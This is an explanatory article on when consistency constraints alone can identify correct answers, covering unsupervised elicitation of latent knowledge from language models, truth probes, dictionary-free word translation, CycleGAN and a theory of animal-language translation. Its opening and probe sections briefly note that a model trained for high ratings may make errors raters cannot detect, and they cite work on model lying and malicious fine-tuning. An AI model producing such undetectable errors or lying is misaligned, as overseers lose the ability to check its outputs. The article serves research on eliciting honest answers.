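# When Consistency Constraints Alone Identify the Truth Without Labels

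## What does it mean for consistency to settle an answer?

A consistency constraint is a condition that relates several answers to one another, such as the rule that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Several machine learning methods use such constraints in place of an answer key. Some match the words of two languages without a dictionary. Others search inside a language model for a pattern that satisfies the negation rule, look for labels that predict one another, or sample many answers and keep the most common. The truth usually satisfies the constraint, but something else may satisfy it equally well, and then the constraint cannot distinguish the two.

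A language model is a neural network that learns from a large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Developers usually train it further on labels, which are answers or ratings that people supply. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, point out that a model trained to imitate human text may repeat human mistakes, and that one trained to get high ratings may produce errors the raters can't detect. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, warn that this problem may get worse as models take on work too complex for people to check. For some questions, nobody can write a trustworthy label. Researchers are therefore interested in unsupervised elicitation, which means getting a model to apply what it has learned to a task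 without giving it correct answers for that task.

### Sixteen labelings of a lost parcel

We can make two statements about a lost parcel: A, "the parcel is in Paris", and B, "the parcel is in France". If we label A, B and their negations, not-A and not-B, each as true or false, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible labelings. Twelve are absurd because they give a statement and its negation the same label. Negation consistency rules these out, leaving four.

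| A (Paris) | B (France) | Where the parcel would be | Fits "A implies B"? | Result of swapping every label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | Paris, in France | yes | outside France, not in Paris |
| true | false | Paris, outside France | no | elsewhere in France |
| false | true | elsewhere in France | yes | Paris, outside France |
| false | false | outside France, not in Paris | yes | Paris, in France |

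Suppose the parcel is in Paris, so the top row is correct. Negation gives no reason to prefer that row. Swapping "true" and "false" throughout any valid labeling produces another valid labeling. A change that leaves every constraint satisfied as well as before is called a symmetry, and this one pairs the top row with the bottom row and the two middle rows with each other. The top and bottom rows both group A with B, while the middle rows both group A with not-B. Within each pair, the rows differ only in which group they label true. A method that finds the right two groups but cannot determine which one is true has a sign ambiguity.

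Human judges can produce this ambiguity too. *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (2016) models workers of differing reliability who answer questions with two possible answers. It shows that reversing the sign of every worker's ability leaves the pattern of responses unchanged, because workers who are wrong at a given rate agree with one another as often as workers who are right at that rate.

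Anything in Paris is in France, so A implies B, which rules out the second row. Swapping true and false is no longer a symmetry, because it turns the third row, which is allowed, into the second, which is not. But three candidates remain, and only one is true. The top and bottom rows are still mirror images of each other, so the implication does not help settle the sign for this parcel.

Burns and colleagues suggest using conjunctions to fix the sign. Suppose a method has put two statements in opposite groups. One of them must be false, so "both hold" is false, and the group it falls into is the false group. ("At least one holds" falls into the true group.) This works only if the two statements differ in truth value. If both are true, or both false, their conjunction falls into the same group as they do, and the sign remains undetermined. The test also presupposes the grouping. By logic alone,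 adding "A and B" to two unrelated statements still leaves four possible labelings, each of which determines the label for "A and B".

Burns and colleagues did not use the trick in their experiments. They scored each set of predictions under both possible signs and reported the higher accuracy, which by construction cannot fall below 50 percent. Canavan and colleagues likewise used the correct answers to choose the sign for their unsupervised classifiers. Both groups therefore relied on a small amount of supervision, enough to make a single choice between two options.

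The number of possible labelings grows quickly as statements are added. Twenty unrelated statements and their negations have about 1.1 trillion labelings, of which 1,048,576 give every statement the opposite value from its negation. If the twenty form a chain in which each implies the next, only 21 labelings remain, including one where all twenty are true and one where all twenty are false. Logical relations alone can never determine which ordinary factual statements are true, because every way the world could be corresponds to a labeling that satisfies those relations. They settle only what is the same in all of those worlds, and anything more has to come from data or a further assumption.

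### The general test

What the parcel lacks is identifiability: the property that only one answer, or one up to a stated ambiguity, fits the data and the assumptions, however much data there is. Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, give a definition broad enough to cover labelings as well as statistical models. It starts from a set of possible states of affairs. A function λ gives what an observer would see in each state s, and a function θ gives the answer to the question of interest in that state. Given an observation ℓ, the question has a settled answer if there is one value v such that

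θ(s) = v for every state s with λ(s) = ℓ.

In practice, this means finding every solution that fits and checking whether they all give the same answer. For the parcel, the states are the sixteen labelings, λ records whether a labeling meets the constraints, and θ gives the label of A. The labelings that meet the constraints do not all give A the same label, so A is open.

The test applies to each question separately, so it can settle one question and leave a related one open. If x² = 4, for example, the absolute value of x must be 2, but x could be positive or negative. Whether a question is settled also depends on what is observed. Learning that the parcel is outside France shows that A is false, but learning that it is in France leaves A open.

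The economist Tjalling Koopmans, who coined the term "identifiability" in 1949, distinguished this problem from that of small samples. Identification concerns what even an infinite number of observations would fail to reveal. For example, the equation x + y = 10 doesn't determine x or y, though it does determine 3x + 3y, which is 30 in every solution. Repeating the equation any number of times doesn't change this. Adding the independent equation x − y = 2 does, because x must then be 6 and y must be 4.

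Rydel (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning*, trained small neural networks on a larger version of this problem. Each object in an artificial world has a learned position, each relation has a learned displacement, and each training fact is a linear equation connecting them. The networks had to learn that one displacement was the sum of two others, just as a step north-east is a step north plus a step east. In one experiment, the training facts did not determine that rule. Networks trained on the same facts for 2,000 more passes answered 10.9, 3.2 and 2.6 percent of the withheld questions correctly, with one, two and three layers respectively. Matched networks that also trained on one additional fact, chosen to connect the relations, reached 77.4, 100 and 100 percent.

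### What decides a tie

When several solutions fit equally well, a method still returns one of them. Inductive bias is whatever determines which one, such as the method's starting point or the form of its model. Suppose a computer solves x + y = 10 by gradient descent, repeatedly adjusting x and y in the direction that most reduces the error. Both numbers move by the same amount at each step, so their difference never changes. A start at (0, 0) ends at (5, 5), and a start at (4, 0) ends at (7, 3). Both results satisfy the equation exactly and differ only because of the starting point. Rydel derives the same behavior for the single-layer networks, where whatever the facts leave unconstrained keeps its starting value. In deeper networks those quantities can change, so the network's design also affects which solution is returned, even though the evidence still doesn't single one out.

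An inductive bias toward strong patterns will lead a method to the truth if truth happens to be the pattern that the model represents most strongly. This success depends on an empirical fact about the model, which might not hold for another model or another set of questions. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove that patterns other than truth can satisfy the negation constraint of Burns and colleagues equally well, and they see no principled reason to expect the bias to favor knowledge.

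### Ties, false assumptions and failed searches

A consistency method can return a wrong answer because several solutions fit equally well and its inductive bias favors a bad one. Searching longer or adding more data of the same kind won't break such a tie; the method needs a new constraint or a label. Ties can remain even under demanding tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) searches small trained networks for the part that produces each network's behavior and for an explanation of what that part computes. Many different parts reproduced the behavior perfectly, and each part had several valid explanations.

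A false assumption can exclude the true answer. If the parcel is in Paris, Texas, then assuming that "in Paris" implies "in France" rules out the true labeling, and choosing carefully among the other three cannot recover it. The assumptions behind real methods carry similar risks. Matching languages without a dictionary requires their vocabularies to have nearly the same shape, and majority voting requires the most common answer to be right. The method of Burns and colleagues requires a model that can judge whether a statement is true and actually does so while processing it. They say it is unclear when these conditions hold.

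The remaining possibility is that the best-fitting solution is correct but the algorithm never finds it. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes an algorithm, internal coherence maximization (ICM), that looks for labels which are logically consistent and predict one another. Finding the best set exactly is computationally infeasible beyond about a thousand examples, so ICM uses an approximate search. In preliminary trials, labeling every example at the start, whether at random or with the model's own first guesses, often trapped the search in a poor solution. ICM therefore starts with a limited number of random labels and adds others one at a time.

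Anyone who has correct answers for a test set can separate these causes by scoring the true labeling with the method's own criterion and comparing that score with the score of the labeling the method returned. If the scores are equal, there is a tie. If the true labeling scores worse, the assumption is false for this data, and a stronger search would only find wrong answers more reliably. If the true labeling scores better, the search failed. Real cases can be mixed, as when two labelings nearly tie and noise in the search determines which one is returned, but the comparison still shows which repair is worth trying.

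### True, encoded as true, and believed

Several of the methods work on a model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally while processing an input. A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to read out one property. The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results, and turns the total into a prediction such as "true" or "false". Training a probe normally requires labeled examples.

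*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, explains that a probe's high accuracy shows that one can decode a property from the activations, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also be detecting something correlated with the property, such as word frequency instead of part of speech. One check is to train the same kind of probe on random labels. If it does nearly as well there, its accuracy on the real task is poor evidence that the activations encode the property.

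A further difficulty is that a probe for truth could give the same readings on easy questions whether it tracks what is true, what the model encodes as true, or what some person or character believes. What the model encodes may include errors absorbed from its training text. A modern language model very likely encodes the fact that the Earth orbits the Sun, but it will deny this when playing Aristotle. Latent knowledge is information that a model encodes but that may not appear in its outputs, so it falls under the second possibility. Recovering it perfectly would still give a wrong answer wherever the model encodes an error.

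In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) measured how far what a model says can differ from what it encodes as true. They trained probes on 800 true and 800 false statements and scaled the readings so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1. They then trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to play historical characters, using 300 in-character answers for each. The model identified itself as the character 98.4 percent of the time, but the readings for falsehoods the character would have believed rose by only 0.05. The probes can register larger shifts, since a different kind of training, which leaves a model broadly malicious, raised the readings for falsehoods about historical evils by 0.28.

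Role-play lowered the probes' readings of falsehoods less when the character would have believed them, and under prompting this held for all fifteen characters. This suggests that the activations a truth probe reads also carry some information about the character's opinions. Sturgeon and colleagues also acknowledge that their probes may track something related to truth, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

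*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of whether models lie, acknowledges the debate over whether models have beliefs of their own. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) approach the question practically. For each case, such as a patient who may have kidney disease, they infer one number from a model's answers to some prompts and use it to predict the model's answers to others. With highly capable models, the predictions put outcomes in the right order in roughly 80 to 95 percent of comparisons. This is good evidence that a single degree of belief usefully describes what such a model does, but it is no evidence that the patient has kidney disease, since a model can be coherent and wrong.

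Negation consistency cannot separate these targets because the facts satisfy it, the contents of a well-trained model mostly satisfy it, and so do Aristotle's opinions. Aristotle did not believe both that the Earth moves and that it stands still. Farquhar and colleagues expect future unsupervised methods, even those that use richer constraints than negation, to still have trouble distinguishing a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

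## How can two languages be matched without a dictionary?

Suppose someone has large collections of English and Italian text, but nothing that connects the two. Each collection still shows how the words of that language relate to one another. If English speakers use "cat" more like "dog" than like "Tuesday", Italian speakers probably do the same with the Italian words. The consistency constraint is therefore that translation should preserve how similar words are to one another.

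A program can represent each word as a vector, a list of often 300 numbers, and adjust the vectors until words that occur in similar contexts have similar numbers. If we treat each vector as the coordinates of a point, a vocabulary becomes a cloud of points in which words used in similar ways are close together. The coordinates can't be compared directly between languages, because each training run orients its cloud arbitrarily. But in 2013 researchers noticed that the clouds of different languages, even English and Vietnamese, have similar shapes, and they used a dictionary of 5,000 word pairs to learn a map from one cloud to the other. Doing this without the dictionary depends on approximate isomorphism, the assumption that the two clouds have nearly the same shape, so that one can be laid over the other.

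### Three words and six matchings

Suppose three English words a, b and c have distances ab = 3, bc = 4 and ca = 5, and their true translations are a′, b′ and c′. The words can be matched one to one in six ways. For each matching, the table shows the total amount by which the three English distances differ from the distances between the proposed translations.

| a, b, c matched to | a′b′ = 3, b′c′ = 4, c′a′ = 5 | a′b′ = 4, b′c′ = 3, c′a′ = 5 |
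|---|---|---|
| a′, b′, c′ (true) | 0 | 2 |
| a′, c′, b′ | 4 | 4 |
| b′, a′, c′ | 2 | 4 |
| b′, c′, a′ | 4 | 2 |
| c′, a′, b′ | 4 | 4 |
| c′, b′, a′ | 2 | 0 |

When the two languages have the same distances, as in the middle column, only the true matching fits perfectly. This depends on the three distances being different from one another. If they were all equal, all six matchings would fit perfectly, and the distances could not identify the true one.

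In the last column, two of the distances between the true translations are exchanged. Exactly one matching still fits perfectly, but it translates a as c′ and c as a′. A method that minimizes the mismatch assumes that translation preserves distances. That assumption is false here, so the method will reject the true matching, which fits worse.

Such accidents become rarer as the vocabulary grows. A thousand words have 499,500 distances between them, and swapping the translations of two words affects 1,996 of those, which is too many for a few random discrepancies to make the swap look better than the correct matching. A systematic difference between the languages can still make a wrong matching look better, however large the vocabulary is.

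### From two clouds to a dictionary

Two full vocabularies have too many possible matchings to try them all. In *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017) instead looked for a single map that carries one language's whole cloud of word vectors onto the other's. They trained the vectors separately on each language's Wikipedia and kept the 200,000 most frequent words. The map is a 300 × 300 matrix W that takes an English word's vector x to a point Wx in the Italian space.

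Training keeps W close to orthogonal. An orthogonal matrix can rotate or reflect the cloud but cannot stretch it, so it leaves the distances between English words unchanged. A matrix of this kind and size has only 44,850 adjustable quantities to place 200,000 words, so it cannot swap two words while keeping all the others in place.

The first stage is a contest between W and a second network, the discriminator. The discriminator receives a vector z, which is either a mapped English vector or an Italian one, and estimates the probability P(z) that it came from English. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator to reduce

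L_D = −average of log P(Wx) − average of log(1 − P(y))

and adjusting W to reduce the same expression with the two answers swapped:

L_W = −average of log(1 − P(Wx)) − average of log P(y).

Here x is an English vector and y is an Italian one. Training makes the discriminator better at telling the languages apart, and adjusts W to move the English cloud so that they are harder to tell apart. If even a good discriminator does no better than chance, the clouds overlap. Training uses no word pairs. The discriminator receives only the 50,000 most frequent words in each language, because vectors for rare words are less reliable.

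Conneau and colleagues also tried a simpler method, matching only the average position and spread of the two clouds, but it failed. The difficulty comes from a symmetry. Even when the spread differs along each of the 300 main axes, so that the axes can be paired up, it doesn't show which ends of the paired axes correspond. That leaves 2³⁰⁰ orientations with the same average and spread. Only finer features of the clouds, such as one side being denser than the other, can distinguish these orientations, and the discriminator can detect such features.

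The second stage builds a provisional dictionary from frequent words. After W maps the English words, the method keeps a pair only if each word is the other's nearest neighbor. These entries are pseudo-labels, meaning the method produced them itself and uses them as if they were correct.

The third stage uses this dictionary to improve the map. Let the columns of X be the vectors of its English words and the columns of Y those of their Italian partners. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the rotation or reflection that brings X closest to Y, and it has an exact solution:

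W* = argmin ‖WX − Y‖_F = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ = SVD(YXᵀ).

The minimum is over orthogonal matrices, and ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a matrix into an orthogonal part, a stretch Σ along perpendicular axes, and another orthogonal part. Dropping the stretch leaves the best orthogonal map. The new W yields a better dictionary, which yields a better W, though rounds after the first usually added less than one percentage point of accuracy. If the first stage produced a wrong alignment, this stage will fit the wrong pairs just as closely.

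The last component is a corrected measure of closeness. In spaces with many dimensions, some points, called hubs, are the nearest neighbor of a great many others, so a plain nearest-neighbor rule would give many English words the same translation. Cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS) penalizes words that are close to everything:

CSLS(Wx, y) = 2 cos(Wx, y) − r_T(Wx) − r_S(y).

The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. r_T(Wx) is the average cosine between the mapped English word and its ten nearest Italian words, and r_S(y) is the average between the Italian word and its ten nearest mapped English words. Suppose an English word has a cosine of 0.70 with a hub and 0.65 with its real translation. If r_S is 0.65 for the hub and 0.45 for the translation, and r_T is 0.50, the hub scores 0.25 and the translation scores 0.35. For a given English word, r_T is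 the same for every Italian candidate, so it doesn't affect their ranking. It does affect the ranking of English candidates for an Italian word, which the mutual-neighbor test also requires.

Researchers also have to decide when to stop training and which settings to use, normally by checking against known translations. Conneau and colleagues instead used the average cosine similarity between 10,000 frequent words and their proposed translations, which tracked the real accuracy closely in their experiments. Because this still measures fit, a criterion of this kind would give its best score to the wrong matching in the three-word example with exchanged distances. On the language pairs where the assumption held best, such as Spanish and English, the method slightly outperformed one trained on a 5,000-word dictionary.

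### From words to sentences, and back again

A word-by-word dictionary ignores word order and context. *Unsupervised Machine Translation Using Monolingual Corpora Only* (2017) uses one as a starting point for a system that translates whole sentences. The main addition is back-translation, in which the current system translates a real Italian sentence into rough English and then trains to recover the original Italian from it. The target is always real text, even when the input is poor. *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation* (2017) alternates back-translation with training the system to repair deliberately scrambled sentences.

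Back-translation rewards a system for recovering its original input. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (2017) applied the same idea to images as an explicit constraint. Its method, CycleGAN, converts images of one kind into another, such as horses into zebras, without matched examples. It trains a map G from the first kind to the second and a map F in the other direction. Discriminators push the outputs of each map to look like real images of the right kind, and cycle consistency requires that F(G(x)) ≈ x and G(F(y)) ≈ y. Without this constraint, a network could pair the images at random and still satisfy the discriminators.

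But a random pairing also passes the round-trip test if the return map reverses it. The wrong matching in the three-word example takes a to c′, and its inverse takes c′ back to a. Cycle consistency excludes maps that lose information, such as one that turns every horse into the same zebra. An orthogonal W never loses information, because its transpose always undoes it, so a perfect round trip cannot help to choose between orthogonal maps. Round trips can still make training easier. *Two Way Adversarial Unsupervised Word Translation* (2019) trained maps in both directions together and generally got better translations.

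Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020), in *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space*, worked out exactly how much the two requirements leave open. Suppose G and F satisfy both perfectly, and let φ be an invertible rearrangement of the first set of images that leaves its distribution unchanged. Then the pair G∘φ and φ⁻¹∘F, where ∘ means "applied after", is perfect as well. Applying φ first doesn't alter the distribution that G receives, so the outputs still match the target. The round trip still works because

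φ⁻¹(F(G(φ(x)))) = φ⁻¹(φ(x)) = x.

They also proved that, conversely, any two perfect solutions differ by exactly one such rearrangement, so there are as many perfect solutions as rearrangements.

A distribution can usually be rearranged in many ways that leave it unchanged. Reflecting a bell curve about its mean μ (x → 2μ − x) is one example, and so is any rotation of a round bell-shaped cloud in many dimensions. Lopsided distributions have such rearrangements too. Shrestha and Fu (2024) proved in *Towards Identifiable Unsupervised Domain Translation* that a continuous one exists for any distribution with a continuous, everywhere positive density on a region without holes. The exceptions are collections of separate items that all have different probabilities. If every word had its own frequency and translation preserved frequencies exactly, we could match two languages by ranking the words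 in each by frequency, but real translations don't preserve frequencies that well.

Networks do learn these rearrangements. Moriakov and colleagues trained CycleGAN to translate a set of handwritten digits into the same set, where the natural solution is to change nothing. The network instead tended to permute the digits, for example turning 2s into 6s and 6s into 2s. In another experiment, they translated between two types of brain scan and then flipped the outputs left to right. Flipping raised the loss only from 0.83 to 1.01, while agreement with the true scans fell from 23.8 to 15.4 decibels. Adding a penalty for changing the image made the loss much more sensitive to flipping but did little to improve the accuracy of the unflipped scans. Moriakov and colleagues advise against using CycleGAN for critical tasks such as medical imaging when the two kinds of image differ substantially.

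*Optimal Unsupervised Domain Translation* (2019) reports a similar result with 0s and 1s placed on different sides of an image. Two tasks called for different transformations, but CycleGAN learned the same one for both, so it preserved the intended meaning in only one task.

### Conditions that leave one map

To make the map unique, a method has to rule out the rearrangements, for example by restricting the form of the map, as Conneau and colleagues did. If an orthogonal map W matches the two clouds perfectly, another can do so only if some rotation or reflection leaves the Italian cloud unchanged. A perfectly round cloud has infinitely many such rotations and reflections, so the Italian cloud must be irregular as well as similar in shape to the English one.

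Shrestha and Fu do not assume a particular form for the map, but they require it to match several distributions at once. Reflecting a bell curve about its mean leaves it unchanged, but the same reflection moves a second bell curve with the same spread and a different mean. So if we know which images belong to which of several groups, requiring the map to carry each group onto its counterpart rules out any rearrangement that changes any group's distribution. Their condition for uniqueness is that, for any two separate connected regions, at least one group has a different probability of falling in each. This is demanding because it must hold for every such pair of regions. They also show that if the condition fails only for regions up to r across, the map's error is at most 2rL, where L limits how much the true map can stretch distances.

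Adding groups quickly raises the chance of identifying the map. If each pair of groups fails the condition with probability at most ρ, then by the theorem, I groups identify the map with probability at least 1 − ρ^(I(I−1)/2). With ρ = 0.5, this lower bound is 50 percent for two groups and about 98 percent for four. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that pairs fail independently, which may be optimistic when pairs share groups.

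In one test, each digit image had to be turned into the same image rotated by 90 degrees. A method that used the ten digit labels as groups produced images with an average perceptual distance of 0.11 from the correct ones, compared with 0.25 to 0.34 for six earlier methods. It had no matched pairs of images, but it could use the labels to match 7s with rotated 7s. Most of the earlier methods' errors came from matching digits with the wrong digits.

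Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment*, replace the group labels with one known pair and an assumption about which inputs influence which outputs. For each input coordinate, some set of output coordinates must share only that input as a common influence. Among the invertible maps that match the distributions and get the known pair right, they look for the one with the fewest influences.

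The proof narrows the possibilities in three steps. First, under a further technical condition, seeking the fewest influences leaves only maps that differ from the truth by shuffling coordinates and reshaping each one separately. Second, matching the distributions leaves finitely many reshapings, because only two continuous, invertible maps carry one single-coordinate distribution onto another, one increasing and one decreasing. Third, a randomly chosen known pair is almost certain to conflict with every remaining false candidate. Shrestha and colleagues say that up to ten pairs are usually enough for images of 128 × 128 pixels.

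One known pair is enough only because the other assumptions have already ruled out most matchings. If three words are all the same distance apart, learning that a means a′ still leaves two matchings, because the other two words can be swapped.

### Translation with a prior

All of these methods assume that the two collections have matching content. That is reasonable for two Wikipedias, but not for English and sperm whale communication, because people write about many things that whales don't discuss, such as smartphones. In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) ask when translation could still work. Their theory uses no parallel text and requires only that the translated whale messages be plausible English, not that they be distributed like English.

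The theory starts from a set of candidate translators, each of which turns different source texts into different English texts. One of them, f⋆, is correct. It stands for what someone fluent in both languages would produce, and a candidate's error is the fraction of source texts that it translates differently from f⋆. The learner has m source texts x₁, …, x_m and a prior ρ, which gives the probability of any English text as a translation. It chooses the translator f that minimizes

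log 1/ρ(f(x₁)) + … + log 1/ρ(f(x_m)),

which is the one whose translations are jointly the most probable.

A language model could supply the prior. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, assigned "I just ate a giant cheeseburger" about 13 times the probability of the same sentence with "squid" in place of "cheeseburger". After the words "A sperm whale said:", it assigned the squid sentence more than 5,000 times the probability of the cheeseburger one. Such a prior can expose errors that aren't apparent in single sentences. If a translator always renders "reef" as "ocean basin", each sentence may be fluent, but the translation will eventually place sea turtles in the deep ocean, which is implausible. In one such passage, the mistake made the text about a thousand times less probable.

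Other mistakes may never be detected. Swapping "left" and "right" throughout a language would leave most sentences as plausible as before. Goldwasser and colleagues call such candidates plausible ambiguities, and note that some can be resolved only with supervision. These ambiguities correspond to the rearrangements in CycleGAN, and the main goal of the theory is to show when few of them remain.

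### Two artificial languages

In the first model, a language is a collection of facts about pairs of things, such as which animal eats which. English has n animals, and each possible fact is true with probability p. The source language covers r of the animals. Each of its facts agrees with English with probability α and is otherwise redrawn at random. A translator must use the same name for an animal in every sentence, which helps identify the words. For example, the Welsh sentence "bwytaodd siarc siarc" repeats an animal, and the only English sentence that does so is "sharks eat sharks", so "siarc" is probably "shark". The translator can then work out the animals that appear alongside sharks in turn.

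With at least 99 percent probability, provided that p is below 0.99, the chosen translator's error is at most a constant times

log n / (α²pr) + (1/α) √(r log n / m).

The second term shrinks as the learner gets more text, but the first doesn't, because it reflects ambiguities in the facts themselves. If the only facts are that A eats B, B eats C and C eats A, three different assignments of names fit, no matter how often the sentences recur.

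The first term also explains why a more complex language can be easier to translate. Adding an animal adds one name to find, but also possible facts connecting that animal to all the others. Specifying a translator takes roughly r log n bits, while the number of source facts is about pr², so the number of facts grows faster than the number of unknowns. More common ground also helps, because doubling α divides the first term by four.

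These results describe trends, and their constants are large. Suppose the languages agree completely, half of all possible facts are true, and the source text is unlimited. For ten animals, the full bound on the error rate is about 150, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The bound falls below 10 percent only at about 56,000 animals. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore also ran simulations with ten English words, trying every possible translator. Errors fell as α rose and as the source language grew from one word to ten, as predicted, even though the theorem guarantees nothing at these sizes.

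The second model, called common nonsense, drops all structure within sentences. It starts with a set of plausible English texts that contains every correct translation, and then removes each text from both languages with probability α. The removed texts are things that nobody would say in either language, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow". If there are |Θ| candidate translators and |T| texts in the source language before the removal, the error is at most a constant times

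log |Θ| / (α · min(m, |T|)).

The argument roughly amounts to testing translators and eliminating those that produce nonsense. A translator that gets a fraction ε of texts wrong produces nonsense on a random text with probability about αε, so it produces none on m texts with probability about e^(−αεm). To eliminate all |Θ| bad candidates, αεm must exceed roughly log |Θ|. The error bound depends on m much as it does when learning from correct translations, except for the factor α and a floor set by the size of the source language. A second theorem shows that, for some sets of translators, no method can do better by more than a constant factor.

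The simulation of this model used 100,000 source sentences, a million English sentences and 100,000 randomly generated translators. If half of the English sentences are nonsense, each source sentence eliminates about half of the remaining wrong translators, so fewer than one is expected to remain after 17 sentences. The average error did fall with more samples and with a larger share of nonsense. But random translators are easy to eliminate because they get almost everything wrong. A translator that only exchanges "left" and "right" would be much harder to eliminate.

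### What the theory assumes

The correct translator has to be among the candidates, and the candidates have to be few relative to the complexity of the language. The first model restricts the candidates to translators that use the same name for an animal in every sentence, and the second limits the length of the translator's description. If every one-to-one function were a candidate, the bounds would exceed 1 and guarantee nothing. Conneau and colleagues' method restricts the candidates by requiring the mapping to be orthogonal.

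The prior must also favor correct translations. In the common-nonsense model, it must never rule one out. The requirement is weaker in the knowledge model, where a true fact may be missing from English, but correct translations must still be plausible more often than incorrect ones.

Randomness is the assumption that does the most to remove ambiguities. Both models draw the facts or the nonsense at random, without regard to the candidate translators, so a wrong translator can fit only by chance, and this becomes less likely as the language grows. Goldwasser and colleagues point out in a related model that an adversary who saw the plausible texts first could design a wrong translator that fits them perfectly. In real languages, a wrong translator can fit even without an adversary, because oppositions such as left and right are built into how people describe the world.

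Finally, the theorems show that enough information exists but don't give a fast way to use it. Trying every translator is feasible for ten words but not for a real vocabulary. Even a successful search would be hard to verify from the translations alone. Goldwasser and colleagues describe two beings who talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural.

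## When does matching without a dictionary fail?

Conneau and colleagues reported high accuracy for languages such as Spanish and French when both sets of word vectors were trained on Wikipedia text with the same program. Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, tested the method under less favorable conditions. They added six languages and tried matching vectors trained on different kinds of text or with different programs. Accuracy fell to zero in several of these tests.

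### Measuring the difference in shape

The first test was whether the two clouds of word vectors have the same shape. Linking each word to its nearest neighbors turns a vocabulary into a graph. If translation preserved neighbors exactly, a set of English words and their translations would have the same links. But the links differed between the ten most frequent English nouns and their German translations. Out of ten random samples of frequent English nouns, only one had the same links as its Spanish translation. The method still works very well for Spanish, so the useful question is how much mismatch it can tolerate.

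To measure this, Søgaard and colleagues used the Laplacian of each graph, L = D − A. The matrix A has a 1 wherever two words are linked, and D lists each word's number of links along its diagonal. The eigenvalues of L summarize the structure of the graph and don't depend on which word is which. The measure compares the k largest eigenvalues of the two graphs:

Δ = (λ₁₁ − λ₂₁)² + … + (λ₁ₖ − λ₂ₖ)²,

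where λ₁ᵢ and λ₂ᵢ are the i-th largest eigenvalues of the first and second graph. For each graph, they count how many of the largest eigenvalues it takes to exceed 90 percent of the total, and k is the smaller of the two counts. For example, three words linked in a chain have eigenvalues 3, 1 and 0, and three words linked in a triangle have 3, 3 and 0. Here k is 2 and Δ = 0² + 2² = 4. Identical graphs always have Δ = 0, but some different graphs do too, so a low value does not guarantee a match.

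The table shows how often, in percent, the method's first choice was a correct translation. The middle column is for a variant that starts from words spelled the same in both languages.

| Languages | No dictionary | Identical words as a start | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Spanish | 81.9 | 82.6 | 2.07 |
| English–Polish | 46.8 | 52.6 | 2.56 |
| English–Turkish | 32.7 | 39.2 | 3.14 |
| English–Hungarian | 45.1 | 46.6 | 3.27 |
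| Estonian–Finnish | 29.6 | 24.4 | 3.98 |
| English–Greek | 0.1 | 43.0 | 5.01 |
| English–Estonian | 0.0 | 31.5 | 6.61 |
| English–Finnish | 0.1 | 28.0 | 7.33 |

Accuracy without a dictionary falls as Δ rises, with a correlation of about −0.89, but the sample is only eight language pairs. Søgaard and colleagues also computed Δ from words whose translations they knew, so someone without a dictionary could not calculate it the same way.

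Finnish and Estonian are difficult to match with English but not with each other. Both have more than ten grammatical cases, but this can't be the whole explanation, because Hungarian has as many and is easier to match with English, while Greek is difficult to match despite having only three. Søgaard and colleagues suspect that it also matters whether a language marks grammar on the main word of a phrase or on the words that depend on it.

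The method can fail for Spanish too. Søgaard and colleagues trained English and Spanish vectors on parliamentary proceedings, Wikipedia and medical documents, using 1.1 million sentences each time. The method worked when both languages were trained on the same kind of text, although the smaller Wikipedia sample reduced accuracy from about 81 to 47 percent. Accuracy was close to zero when the kinds of text differed.

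Changing the training program had an equally large effect. The English vectors came from skip-gram, which learns to predict the surrounding words from a given word. Replacing the Spanish skip-gram vectors with vectors from CBOW, which predicts a word from its surroundings, reduced accuracy from 81.9 percent to 0.0. On their own, the CBOW vectors matched human judgments of word similarity about as well as the skip-gram ones. Smaller changes to skip-gram's settings reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points.

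### A failed search or a false assumption?

Much of the failure is in the search for a map. One variant skips the contest between the map and the discriminator, fits an orthogonal map to words spelled identically in both languages, and then refines it as Conneau and colleagues do. For Greek, this raises accuracy from 0.1 to 43.0 percent. The unsupervised method also searches among orthogonal maps, so a fairly good map was available, but the method failed to find it.

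Søgaard and colleagues also mention in a footnote that about one run in ten for Estonian, Finnish and Greek did as well as Turkish. These runs used the same data and training criterion as the failed ones and differed only in their random start, so a false assumption cannot explain the difference in results.

The assumption is still less accurate for these languages. Even with the shared words, Finnish reaches only 28.0 percent, compared with 82.6 percent for Spanish. A user without a dictionary can benefit from the rare successes by training many times and keeping the run that scores best on the method's own criterion, but only if the successes score better than the failures.

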